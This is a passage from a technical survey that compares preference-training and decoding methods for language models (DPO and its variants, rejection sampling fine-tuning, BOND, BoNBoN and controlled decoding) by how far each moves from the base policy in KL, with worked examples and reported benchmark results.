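How often each pair appears also matters when the network is limited. A network that can fit every preference rate exactly will do so however common each pair is, but a weaker one fits the common pairs best. DPO's pairs come from a fixed dataset, which may differ greatly from what the trained model writes. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* that because of this shift, DPO's target isn't the tilted policy.

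To find out why online training usually wins in practice, the experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* hold most other factors constant. Offline and online training use the same human labels and the same DPO loss. Offline DPO trains on the labelled pairs. The online version samples 25 summaries per prompt, ranks them with a reward model trained on those same labels, and uses the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o then judged how often each Pythia model's summary beat a human-written one:

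| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of offline training brought the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training steps don't explain the gap. The amount of online data doesn't explain it either, since nearly tripling the number of prompts added only about half a point.

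The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network needs fewer labels to learn a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at selecting best-of-n summaries as a larger one.

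The advantage of online training also nearly disappeared on two tasks where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. On two-word summaries, online DPO won 23.2% of comparisons and offline DPO won 21.9%. On the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary that the model couldn't see. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and 0.352 after a further online round.

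Poor coverage would explain the two-word result equally well, because there are far fewer two-word summaries to cover. It explains the ROUGE-L result less easily, which makes that result better evidence for the paper's account. None of these comparisons matched the models by KL, so part of the online advantage may come from a difference in KL budget.

### Why β is not a KL budget

Even at the exact optimum, the KL for a given β depends on how widely the rewards vary. In training, it also depends on how closely the model fits the labels. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes β as the inverse temperature of a classifier that predicts which response people prefer. For a 95% confident prediction, β times the difference in log-ratios must be 2.9, so the difference must be 5.9 at β = 0.5, 29 at β = 0.1 and 59 at β = 0.05.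 How confident the model becomes depends on the network, the learning rate and the length of training.

The resulting KL can be very large. After one pass through a summarisation dataset, the DPO models that Song and colleagues trained had KLs of 45 nats with 1.4 billion parameters and 69 nats with 2.8 billion, although no summary exceeded 53 tokens. Best-of-n would need about 10²⁰ draws to reach 45 nats, so it can't be compared with DPO at that budget. The larger model drifted further, unlike in the runs by Rafailov and colleagues, so model size alone doesn't predict which model will drift more.

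The choice of loss also matters. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, IPO generally reached lower KL than DPO or SLiC under the same constraint. All three losses contain β, but their target margins differ.

Lee and colleagues change β during training. For each preference pair, their method estimates how a slightly larger or smaller β would change the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. It lowers β for that pair if the odds rise steadily as β falls, and raises β if the odds rise steadily as β grows. The average β over the batch becomes the new default. This gave a more efficient trade-off between KL and performance than periodically resetting the reference policy. But the starting β is a poor predictor of the final KL, and different prompts no longer share a single tilt strength.

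### Win rate against KL

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes at seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell with increasing KL, like the gold reward in RLHF. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

Over-optimisation often began within a single pass through the data. In runs with small β, which lets the model move far from π0, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the pass and then fell as the KL kept rising.

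For DPO and SLiC, accuracy on the preference labels had little or no correlation with the win rate, and the training loss predicted it no better. This is consistent with the coverage argument, since policies that fit the labels equally well can produce very different text.

The law Gao and colleagues found for PPO also fits these curves when win rate replaces gold reward, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL, the form of the best-of-n law, fits about as well. So we can't tell from the fit whether DPO over-optimises more like PPO or more like best-of-n. Even a perfect match to the PPO curve wouldn't show that DPO and PPO learn the same policy.

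### Which repairs help

Changing one part of DPO at a time gives some evidence about which condition matters most. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss and preference pairs but adds a KL penalty on the model's own samples, which requires no reward model. On the smaller model, HyPO reduced the KL from 45 to 27 nats and raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. On the larger model, it reduced the KL from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Limiting drift therefore helps, but HyPO still won less often than PPO had in a similar experiment, so the missing penalty is probably only part of the problem.

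*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss instead. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π(y) / π0(y), the paper's method, χPO, uses z + log z and clips extreme margins. This amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty, which rises much faster than KL when a response becomes far more likely than under π0. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the tilted policy can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as under π0, while the limit for χPO's target is less than 9 times. The paper proves that χPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

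Their summarisation test gave these win rates:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. It is large when β is small or training is long, which is when poor coverage should do the most harm. However, χPO doesn't restore the equivalence with RLHF, because it targets a different policy. In the three-answer model at 0.315 nats, χPO would give the poor, fair and good answers about 3%, 68% and 29% of the time. That is closer to best-of-3 (3%, 70% and 27%) than to the tilted policy (6%, 60% and 34%).

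Online and iterative DPO keep the original loss but replace the data with the model's own responses. Xu and colleagues tested an iterative version on a safety dataset with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Ordinary DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, or 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on the dataset's safe responses. Iterative DPO, with new responses in each round labeled by a reward model, reached 99.9% after four rounds. PPO from the same fine-tuned model reached 99.6%.

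Fresh data thus made the two models' safety rates nearly identical, but the policies still differed. On a separate helpfulness score, the PPO model got 4.47 and the iterative DPO model −2.96.

When Xu and colleagues tested iterative DPO on programming problems, where running the code gave almost perfect feedback, it made a 34-billion-parameter model worse. The model's success rate on introductory problems, with five attempts each, fell from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. This may still be a coverage problem, because whenever the model's own samples all failed, they used correct solutions from the dataset, which the model might rarely have written itself. PPO's lead also depended on careful tuning, since it solved only 18.0% of the same problems with a small batch and without their other improvements.

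## Rejection sampling fine-tuning

Unlike online DPO, which trains on both good and bad responses from the model, rejection sampling fine-tuning discards the bad ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. In theory, the resulting model behaves exactly like best-of-n while generating only one response per prompt. In practice, it can match best-of-n poorly, depending on how the developer selects responses and how often the model generates new ones for training.

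### The procedure and its target

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls the method RAFT. It samples n responses to each prompt, keeps the best one or all those above a threshold, and adjusts the weights to maximise the log-probability of the kept responses.

Call the distribution of kept responses π_s. With enough samples, the training loss is the average of −log π(y) over responses from π_s, which equals

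KL(π_s ‖ π) + H(π_s).

The entropy H(π_s), which measures how unpredictable the kept responses are, doesn't depend on the model, so training minimises the forward KL from π_s to the model. This KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the developer keeps the best of n responses, π_s is the best-of-n policy, and a network with unlimited data and capacity would reproduce it exactly.

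The same equation suggests why this takes so much data. Before training, the model is π0, so the loss exceeds its minimum by KL(π_s ‖ π0), which is 0.636 nats for best-of-4. A 50-token summary with about 1 nat of uncertainty per token has a loss of about 50 nats. About 1% of that loss comes from the selection and the rest from unpredictable wording. Gui and colleagues found that imitating the best of eight responses was inefficient and barely improved on the starting model.

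### Why the model misses its target

With one winner per prompt, a large enough network can minimise the loss by memorising the winners. If π0 gives a winning summary a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, a model that always writes that summary is 50 nats from π0 in KL, although its target was 0.636 nats away. Developers stop training long before the model reaches that point, so the final KL depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data as well as on n.

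A network with too little capacity has the opposite problem. Suppose an answer consists of two tokens, each A or B, and only AA and BB are correct. π0 writes all four combinations equally often, so the kept responses are half AA and half BB. If the network can't make the second token depend on the first, its best imitation writes A half the time in each position. This is the same policy as π0, so training achieves nothing. Minimising KL in the usual direction would make the network always write AA, or always BB. It would never be wrong, but it would never write the other correct answer, and its KL from π0 would be 1.39 nats, twice the target's 0.69.

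*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) tested this choice on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes formal proofs. The training target was π0 restricted to correct proofs, and the losses ranged from forward KL to reverse KL. Losses nearer forward KL solved more theorems within 256 attempts, while losses nearer reverse KL succeeded more often on a single attempt, about as often as reinforcement learning. The method draws new samples from the model throughout training, so it tests the direction of the KL rather than ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning.

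For some prompts, none of the sampled solutions are correct. If π0 solves a problem 1% of the time, four samples contain no correct solution 96% of the time. A threshold then drops the prompt, while a best-of-n rule trains the model on a wrong answer. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found no correct solution for 5 of 100 counting problems, even with 192 samples per prompt.

Like a DPO model, the fine-tuned model has no reward model to guide it on new prompts. Its training data also contained no losing responses to contrast with the winning ones.

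### Selection rules at equal KL

Keeping the top 53% of π0's responses gives the same KL as best-of-4 but a lower win rate. The kept responses are spread evenly over the top percentiles, so keeping the top fraction q gives a win rate of 1 − q/2. Matching best-of-4's 80% win rate would require keeping only the top 40%, which raises the KL from 0.636 nats to log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats.

The threshold rule draws 47% of its responses from π0's top quarter, compared with 68% for best-of-4. However, the threshold rule never returns a response from the bottom 47%, while best-of-4 returns one about 5% of the time. The total variation distance between the two policies is 0.26, so switching from one rule to the other at the same KL substantially changes the target.

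Another selection rule targets the tilted policy exactly. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes the classical version, which accepts each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the three-answer model with β = 0.286, this keeps every good answer, 29% of the fair ones and 6% of the poor ones. The kept answers are 33.9% good, 59.9% fair and 6.2% poor, the same as under the tilted policy. Rejection sampling fine-tuning could therefore aim at the same policy as RLHF. However, when β is small, this rule rejects nearly every sample, so developers usually keep a fixed share instead.

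### One threshold for every prompt

A single threshold gives easy prompts more weight in training. Suppose π0 solves one problem 80% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the developer draws 100 samples for each. The easy problem contributes about 80 training examples and the hard one about 5, even though the hard problem's target is much farther from π0 (3.0 nats, compared with 0.22). A model with unlimited capacity and training would still reach both targets, but with a limited number of updates it trains mostly on problems it already solves often.

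Chaudhry's mixed set of 100 problems included 34 hard ones, which the base model solved in at most one of eight attempts. These supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples, or 7%. Removing the problems that the base model solved in all or none of the eight attempts didn't help, perhaps because the number of samples per problem still followed the base model's success rate. Chaudhry suggests capping the kept samples per problem, but didn't test this. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) instead varies how many samples the model draws for each prompt.

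A single threshold also causes a problem with a learned reward, because each prompt's rewards include an arbitrary constant. This constant doesn't affect best-of-n, but it changes which responses pass a shared threshold. If rewards are normally distributed and the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, 16% of responses pass and the target's KL from π0 is 1.84 nats. Adding one standard deviation to every reward for that prompt raises the pass rate to 50% and reduces the KL to 0.69 nats, without changing the ranking.

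### Repeated rounds

Many developers repeat the procedure, sampling each time from the latest model. Suppose each round reproduces best-of-4 perfectly. If a fraction u of π0's responses score no higher than a given response, a draw from the first round's model scores no higher with probability u⁴. This probability becomes (u⁴)⁴, or u¹⁶, after the second round and u⁶⁴ after the third, so three rounds of best-of-4 equal one round of best-of-64. *Faster WIND* (2024) proves more generally that T rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^T.

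| Round | Equivalent policy | KL from the previous round's model | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.64 nats | 0.64 nats |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 0.64 nats | 1.84 nats |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 0.64 nats | 3.17 nats |

The separate KLs add up to only 1.91 nats. A developer who took this sum as the total would think the model was about as far from π0 as best-of-17. The sum is too low because each round's KL is an average over that round's own responses. The final model mostly gives responses from the very top percentiles, whose probability the first round raised almost fourfold. Averaged over the final model's responses, the log-ratios of the three rounds are 1.34, 1.20 and 0.64, which add up to the total KL of 3.17.

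When each round keeps only responses above a reward threshold, the KL from each round adds up exactly. Keeping the top half three times leaves the top eighth, for a total KL of 3 × log 2 = log 8, or 2.08 nats. With pass/fail rewards, a second round changes nothing in the ideal case because every response is already correct. In practice, further rounds help because the first round of fine-tuning only partly imitates the selected responses, and because the improved model can find solutions to problems that had none before.

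### BOND and BoNBoN

Two methods change the loss to imitate best-of-n more closely. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) minimises a weighted average of the forward KL, from best-of-n to the model, and the reverse KL. Minimising the forward KL is ordinary fine-tuning on winners. Minimising the reverse KL is the log-percentile version of RLHF described earlier, with a penalty coefficient of 1/(n − 1).

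They tested this on news summarisation with n = 4, 8 and 16, and estimated the KL between the trained model and best-of-n in both directions, which tests convergence more directly than comparing reward curves. Weighting the two directions equally brought the model close to best-of-n in both, whereas training on one direction alone did worse on the other. With forward KL alone, the model's responses also ranked lower by reward, as one would expect if it spread its probability too widely.

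J-BOND, a version that needs less compute, repeatedly trains the model to imitate best-of-2 sampling from a slowly updated copy of itself. It judges each response against only two samples from that copy, and penalises the response if it scores below both. This only approximates best-of-2. On its own, the penalty would multiply the probability of the worst responses by one sixteenth of the factor it applies to the best ones, whereas best-of-2 nearly eliminates the worst responses.

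On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND earned more reward at a given KL than REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient algorithm) did at any of four penalty strengths. REINFORCE must therefore have fallen short of its target, the tilted policy. The best J-BOND checkpoint also solved 54.2% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 45.4% for the best REINFORCE checkpoint, but the two may have had different KLs.

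BoNBoN, the method from Gui and colleagues, also uses the losing responses. It adds a second term to the fine-tuning loss, which compares the best and worst of n samples. The term is the squared difference between the model's margin (the best response's log-ratio to π0 minus the worst's) and the average margin under best-of-n, which is

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8, this is 18.1 nats. A model trained on the pair term alone can satisfy it by lowering the probability of both responses, as long as the probability of the worst response falls further. In their experiments, this shifted probability to very long answers. The fine-tuning term counteracts this by keeping the winning responses likely.

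Best-of-n isn't exactly the optimum of the pair term, although Gui and colleagues describe it as the optimum of both terms. Its margin is right only on average, and the squared error also penalises variation between pairs. At n = 2, best-of-n has a mean squared error of 1, while π0 reweighted by exp(2u) has an error of 1/3. The reweighted policy wins 65.7% of the time at a KL of 0.15 nats, compared with 66.7% at 0.19 nats for best-of-2, so the two terms favour slightly different policies.

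The BoNBoN experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and summarisation, with n = 8. BoNBoN had a higher win rate at a given KL than DPO, IPO or fine-tuning on winners alone. On dialogue, it won about 85% of comparisons with the starting model, close to the theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8. DPO and IPO could match BoNBoN's win rate, but their responses were nearly twice as long, a change that the estimated KL barely reflected. These results suggest that BoNBoN came close to best-of-8, but don't measure the distance between the two policies.

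### Comparisons with policy-gradient training

On pass/fail tasks, rejection sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have nearly the same ideal target. Keeping only correct responses gives π0 restricted to those responses, and Kruszewski and colleagues show that the tilted policy approaches this distribution as the KL penalty goes to zero.

If the developer draws new samples after every gradient step, fine-tuning on the correct ones follows the same average gradient as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The two methods should therefore become more alike as the developer draws new samples more often.

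Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current model in every iteration, using a pool of about 860,000 maths problems. Their improved version, RAFT++, uses PPO's probability ratios and clipping. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, RAFT++ averaged 56.1% on three benchmarks and GRPO averaged 56.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, RAFT++ averaged 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%.

The policies differ despite these similar scores. RAFT++ moved away from the initial model faster than GRPO early in training, and its entropy fell much more quickly. Its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Repeated sampling can cause this loss of variety even in a method based on forward KL. With four samples per prompt, a solution that makes up 5% of the model's responses has an 81% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, training makes it rarer by raising the probability of the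 solutions that did.

Chaudhry found a much larger gap when the training samples came only from the base model. The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and sets of at most 100 counting problems. Chaudhry tuned the fine-tuning runs with 27 trial configurations but gave GRPO a single fixed recipe. The ranges below cover three training sets:

| Model | Accuracy, most likely answer | Same, hard problems only | Accuracy, random samples |
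|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 29.0% | 42.5% |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 65.9–69.6% | 23.3–29.7% | 51.2–54.4% |
| GRPO | 74.3–78.8% | 40.7–58.0% | 70.1–77.1% |

Fine-tuning improved the random samples without clearly improving the most likely answer. Some of that improvement may come from formatting, since a control run that rewarded only a clearly stated final answer reached 60.3% on random samples. Three rounds of fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap to GRPO. Because GRPO drew new samples 300 times and also learned from failures, the experiment can't show which difference accounts for the rest.

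Neither comparison matched the models by KL, so part of Chaudhry's gap may come from GRPO moving further from the base model. *PhysProver* (2026) ran GRPO on a model already fine-tuned by rejection sampling on the same physics theorems, and overall accuracy stayed at 35.6%. Accuracy rose on particle and string theory and fell on relativity, but the scores fluctuated so much during training that this is only weak evidence that the policy changed.

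## Controlled decoding

Like best-of-n, controlled decoding leaves π0's weights unchanged, but it steers the model during generation, using a prefix scorer that predicts the final reward from a partial response. Any policy over whole responses can be broken down into next-token choices, so controlled decoding could in principle reproduce the tilted policy exactly. The usual prefix scorer leads to a different policy, however, because it doesn't predict the quantity needed to reproduce the tilted one.

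### The tilted policy, token by token

Let s be a partial response and z a candidate for the next token. To find how often the tilted policy begins a response with s, add up π0(y) × exp(λ × r(y)) / Z over every full response y that begins with s. The sum is

π0(s) × E[exp(λ × r) | s] / Z

where E[… | s] is the average over all the ways π0 might complete s. Dividing the same expression for s followed by z by this one gives the next-token probability:

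π_λ(z | s) = π0(z | s) × E[exp(λ × r) | s, z] / E[exp(λ × r) | s].

The denominator is the same for every candidate z. An exact decoder therefore multiplies π0's probability for each token by exp(λ × V), where V is the log-average value

V(s, z) = (1/λ) × log E[exp(λ × r) | s, z]

and then rescales. Mudgal and colleagues use the same rule with the plain average, E[r | s, z], in place of V. They train the scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE fits the prediction for every prefix of a sampled response to that response's final reward. CD-Q fits the prediction for a prefix to the average of the predictions one token later, weighted by π0. Both aim at the plain average.

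The decoder steers every token, so a token that leaves room for later improvement is worth more than its plain average. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Q♯* that the log-average value is the maximum, over all policies, of expected reward minus KL/λ from that point on. The plain average would be correct if the decoder steered one token and then let π0 finish the response alone. Mudgal and colleagues' objective has this form, and they note that it is more restrictive than RLHF's whole-response objective.

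### A worked example

Suppose π0 begins with token A or token B, each with probability 1/2. After B, the reward is always 1. After A, the reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, depending on the second token. The average reward is 1 after either A or B, so the plain-average scorer leaves them at 50% each for any λ. At λ = 1, the average of exp(r) is (1 + e²)/2 = 4.19 after A and e = 2.72 after B. The tilted policy therefore begins with A 61% of the time (4.19 / (4.19 + 2.72)).

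The two decoders use the same rule for the second token, since by then the response is complete and the prediction is just the reward. To compare them at equal KL, raise the plain-average decoder's weight to 1.31, at which both use 0.222 nats:

| Policy | A, reward 0 | B, reward 1 | A, reward 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 1.00 |
| Plain average | 3.4% | 50.0% | 46.6% | 1.43 |
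| Tilted policy | 7.2% | 39.3% | 53.4% | 1.46 |

By the closeness lemma, the plain-average policy is 0.03 nats from the tilted one, but the gap widens at larger budgets. Because the plain-average decoder always writes B half the time, its average reward can't exceed 1.5 and its KL can't exceed 0.35 nats, while the tilted policy approaches a reward of 2 at 1.39 nats. So the two methods have different targets even when both scorers are perfect.

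The log-average exceeds the plain average by roughly λ/2 times the variance of the reward across completions. If this variance is the same after every candidate token, the excess cancels and both decoders give nearly the same policy. The decoders agree exactly in the model that Yang and colleagues used for best-of-n, where tokens are independent and rewards are additive. When tokens depend on earlier ones, a token can lead to a context where later rewards vary more, and the plain average does not account for this. For that case, Balasundaram and Rameshwar compute the exact rule backwards from the last token. The rule depends on how many tokens remain, but this dependence fades far from the end of the response.

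With pass/fail rewards, the plain average is the probability p that π0 will finish correctly. The exact multiplier for a token is 1 + p × (e^λ − 1), while the plain-average decoder uses exp(λ × p). Here is how much each favours the better of two tokens at λ = 10, the strength that Zhou and colleagues use by default:

| Chances of success after the two tokens | Exact rule | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
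| 10% and 1% | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% and 50% | 1.8 times | 55 times |

The plain-average decoder steers too weakly where π0 usually fails and much too strongly where π0 usually succeeds. As λ grows, the exact multiplier becomes proportional to p, so the KL on a prompt can't exceed log(1 / π0's success rate). In the same limit, the plain-average decoder always chooses the token with the highest p, however small its advantage, which can produce a far larger KL.

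### Decoders that use the exact value

Zhou and colleagues construct a case in which the plain average picks the wrong branch. One branch always earns 0.1, and the other earns 1 with a probability of 5% and otherwise 0. As λ grows, the plain-average decoder settles on the first branch, while the tilted policy settles on the second and earns 1 there. They add that the plain-average decoder can also use more KL than the tilted policy, but their calculation leaves out the 3.0 nats (log 20) that the tilted policy needs to reach the rare success within its branch. With those nats included, the plain-average decoder uses more KL only if π0 takes the first branch less than one time in 21.

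Their method, Q♯, trains a network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards from a partial response. The log-average value for any λ follows from that distribution, so one network works at every tilt strength. They used a scorer with 1 billion parameters to steer Llama models with 8 billion on school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH):

| Test and base model | Base accuracy | Plain average | Q♯ | KL, plain average | KL, Q♯ |
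|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The accuracies are close, but the plain-average decoder used two to three times as much KL. The difference in predicted values doesn't explain all of this gap, because Q♯ also collects training data from both π0 and the steered model, and it replaces squared error with a loss suited to reward distributions. On GSM8K validation problems, a second round of data collection added 1.2 points and the new loss added 0.9. Q♯ was still more accurate at equal KL when Zhou and colleagues varied λ. The plain-average decoder's KL rose sharply as λ grew, and its accuracy eventually fell below π0's, which fits the overly strong steering in the table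 of multipliers.

The choice of scorer hardly mattered on another task, which was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. π0 had learned to pick a path at random. Both decoders reached near-perfect accuracy, while REINFORCE and a variant of DPO did no better than random and DPO itself scored zero. With five paths, a policy that always answers correctly has a KL divergence of only log 5, or 1.6 nats, from π0, so training failed to find an accurate policy that was close to π0.

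Other recent methods also build on the exact value. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies how to sample from the tilted policy when the scorer makes errors, and *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses the log-average value in a tree search. The derivation in *W2S-AlignTree* also connects decoding to training, because the log-ratio of a partial response's probability under the tilted policy to its probability under π0 equals λ times the rise in log-average value since the prompt. A perfectly trained RLHF or DPO model would therefore contain the exact scorer in its token probabilities. The plain-average scorer differs from the exact scorer by design.

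### Selecting blocks

Blockwise best-of-K uses the scorer less often, choosing among K continuations of M tokens at a time. If M = 1, it chooses at every token. If M is at least the length of the response, it is ordinary best-of-K, provided the scorer matches the reward model on finished responses. For values of M in between, it can combine a good opening from one draw with a good ending from another. Six candidates for each of four blocks give 1,296 possible combinations, though the decoder never generates most of them.

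The KL of the whole response is the expected sum of the KLs of its blocks, and each block's KL is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, the usual best-of-K bound. Beirami and colleagues prove that the total is at most this bound times the expected number of blocks, whichever scorer ranks the candidates. At K = 6, the bound is 0.96 nats for one block and 96 nats for a hundred.

The bound becomes very loose for short blocks because π0 is often nearly certain of the next token. Suppose it writes one token 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. Best-of-6 on this single token has a KL of 0.05 nats if the scorer prefers the common token and 0.25 if it prefers the rare one, while the bound is 0.96. Mudgal and colleagues found that smaller blocks gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL. Since they used the bound as their KL, at least part of that result may come from the looseness of the bound.

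### Five methods on one plot

Mudgal and colleagues compared controlled decoding with PPO, DPO, IPO and best-of-K, using PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both π0 and the scorer. Their online versions of DPO and IPO sampled two responses from the current model and ranked them by reward, which removes most of the coverage problem that separates offline DPO from RLHF. They limited the comparison to KLs below 10 nats because policies show clear signs of over-optimisation beyond that.

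In the first task, the reward was the logarithm of the response's length, so the proxy and gold rewards were the same. The other tasks were to make dialogue more helpful and harmless and to improve summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge.

| Task | Curves from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Longer responses | Best-of-K level with blockwise CD-Q; token-by-token decoding; PPO, DPO and IPO |
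| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Best-of-K; blockwise decoding; token-by-token decoding close to PPO, DPO and IPO |
| Summaries (three methods) | Best-of-K; blockwise CD-Q; IPO |

These curves don't coincide, so the methods don't converge even in the weakest sense of equal reward at equal KL. Token-by-token decoding did better than PPO and DPO on length, even though it optimises next-token KL with the plain average, while the horizontal axis measures whole-response KL, which PPO and DPO target directly. Imperfect training therefore probably hurt PPO and DPO more than using the wrong value hurt the decoder.

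Blockwise decoding may have fallen behind best-of-K on dialogue because its scorer was weak. Best-of-K ranked finished answers with the reward model, which agreed with 71% of human preferences on test data. The two prefix scorers agreed with only 63%, even when they saw complete responses, so blockwise decoding and best-of-K were in practice optimising different rewards.

The plotted KLs of best-of-K and blockwise decoding are upper bounds, so their lead over the methods with measured KLs is safe. Comparing them with each other is less reliable because the blockwise bound adds up an error for every block. A best-of-K point and a blockwise point plotted at the same KL could have quite different true KLs.

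Mudgal and colleagues report that blockwise decoding reached the same reward as best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates. On the length task, blockwise decoding with K = 6 matched best-of-K with K = 50. They also claim that both methods used similar KL, but this compares one upper bound with another, and nobody measured the distance between the two policies. The reduction in computation doesn't depend on these bounds, because tokens and candidates can be counted directly.

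The KL of a combined method is harder to estimate. Applying blockwise decoding with K = 8 to a DPO model did about as well as K = 32 on the original model, at a nominal KL of 5 nats. Half of this was the DPO model's KL from π0, and half was the upper bound for blockwise selection from the DPO model. As with repeated rounds of best-of-n, adding the two can underestimate the total, because selection favours responses that DPO had already made more likely. Using an upper bound has the opposite effect. The combination's narrow lead at larger KLs is therefore uncertain.

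### Where in a response the KL goes

The tilted policy uses KL at a token only if π0 gives several candidates appreciable probability and their log-average values differ. In the example with A and B, it uses 0.02 nats on the first token and 0.20 on the second. The plain-average decoder with the same total KL uses none on the first token and 0.22 nats on the second.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, compared a DPO-trained Llama 3 model with its starting model and found that the next-token KL was high at the beginning of a response and then fell. Generating the first t tokens with the DPO model and the rest with the starting model gave more reward for the same KL than blending the two models at every token.

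The preference data have the same pattern. Qi and colleagues cut every response in a preference dataset to its first 40% and trained a reward model on the shortened responses. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark was 76.4%, compared with 75.9% for full responses, but accuracy fell to about 70% when they kept only a third or a quarter of each response. Halving the responses didn't hurt DPO either. Its length-controlled win rate was 25.2% with half responses and 24.9% with full ones. The result also held for responses written by people, so it isn't just a product of how language models write. Although the reward model's average accuracy barely changed when responses were cut to 40%, it fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on ordinary chat and rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning.

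Once a response begins with a refusal, π0 usually continues refusing, even without further training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that the training gradient therefore concentrates on the first few tokens and leaves later predictions close to π0's.

A large early change may not increase reward much, though. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested Gemma4-31B on school maths. The base model solved 70% of problems when forced to start with its most likely first token, and 55% when forced to start with its 20th most likely. A policy tilted towards correctness would shift the odds between these two tokens by a factor of at most 70/55, or about 1.3. The instruction-tuned model instead puts nearly all its probability on one first token, although it does almost equally well when forced to start with another. Its training had other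 aims besides correct maths, but most of that KL didn't improve its accuracy on this task.

Position is also a poor guide to which tokens a decoder should steer. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests applying a scorer to only some tokens. Steering the earliest tokens worked fairly well for safety but poorly for helpfulness. Steering where π0 was most uncertain about the next token worked better, and the best results usually came from steering 20–80% of tokens. Steering every token could make responses worse, probably because errors in the scorer add KL at each step without adding reward.

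Hu and colleagues' scorer is a further departure from the tilted policy. Its loss requires only that its predictions, averaged over all prefixes of a response, equal the final reward, so the individual predictions need not match either kind of value. For example, a scorer could satisfy the loss by predicting zero for every unfinished response and a huge value for the finished one. Hu and colleagues' scorer still outperformed one trained on the plain average in their tests.

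Reinforcement learning on maths problems changes a model's next-token distributions at few positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba compared these distributions before and after training a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 98% of positions barely changed in a model trained with GRPO, and more than 83% in one trained with DAPO, a GRPO variant without a KL penalty. Changes were largest near the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions throughout the response. The team measured Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69 nats at any position, so these figures show where the distributions changed but not what share of the KL each position contributed.

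The settings of a single algorithm also affect which token positions training changes. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice with DAPO on the same data and altered only the upper clipping limit, which caps how much one update can raise a token's probability. With the smaller upper limit, training changed fewer positions but changed the most affected ones more.

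## Behaviour and internals at equal KL

Training a model on maths may make it worse at writing code, and preference training may shift the political views expressed in a model's answers. If KL on the training prompts determined such side effects, two methods at equal KL would produce the same side effects, even if the resulting models gave different answers on the training task.

### One curve for forgetting

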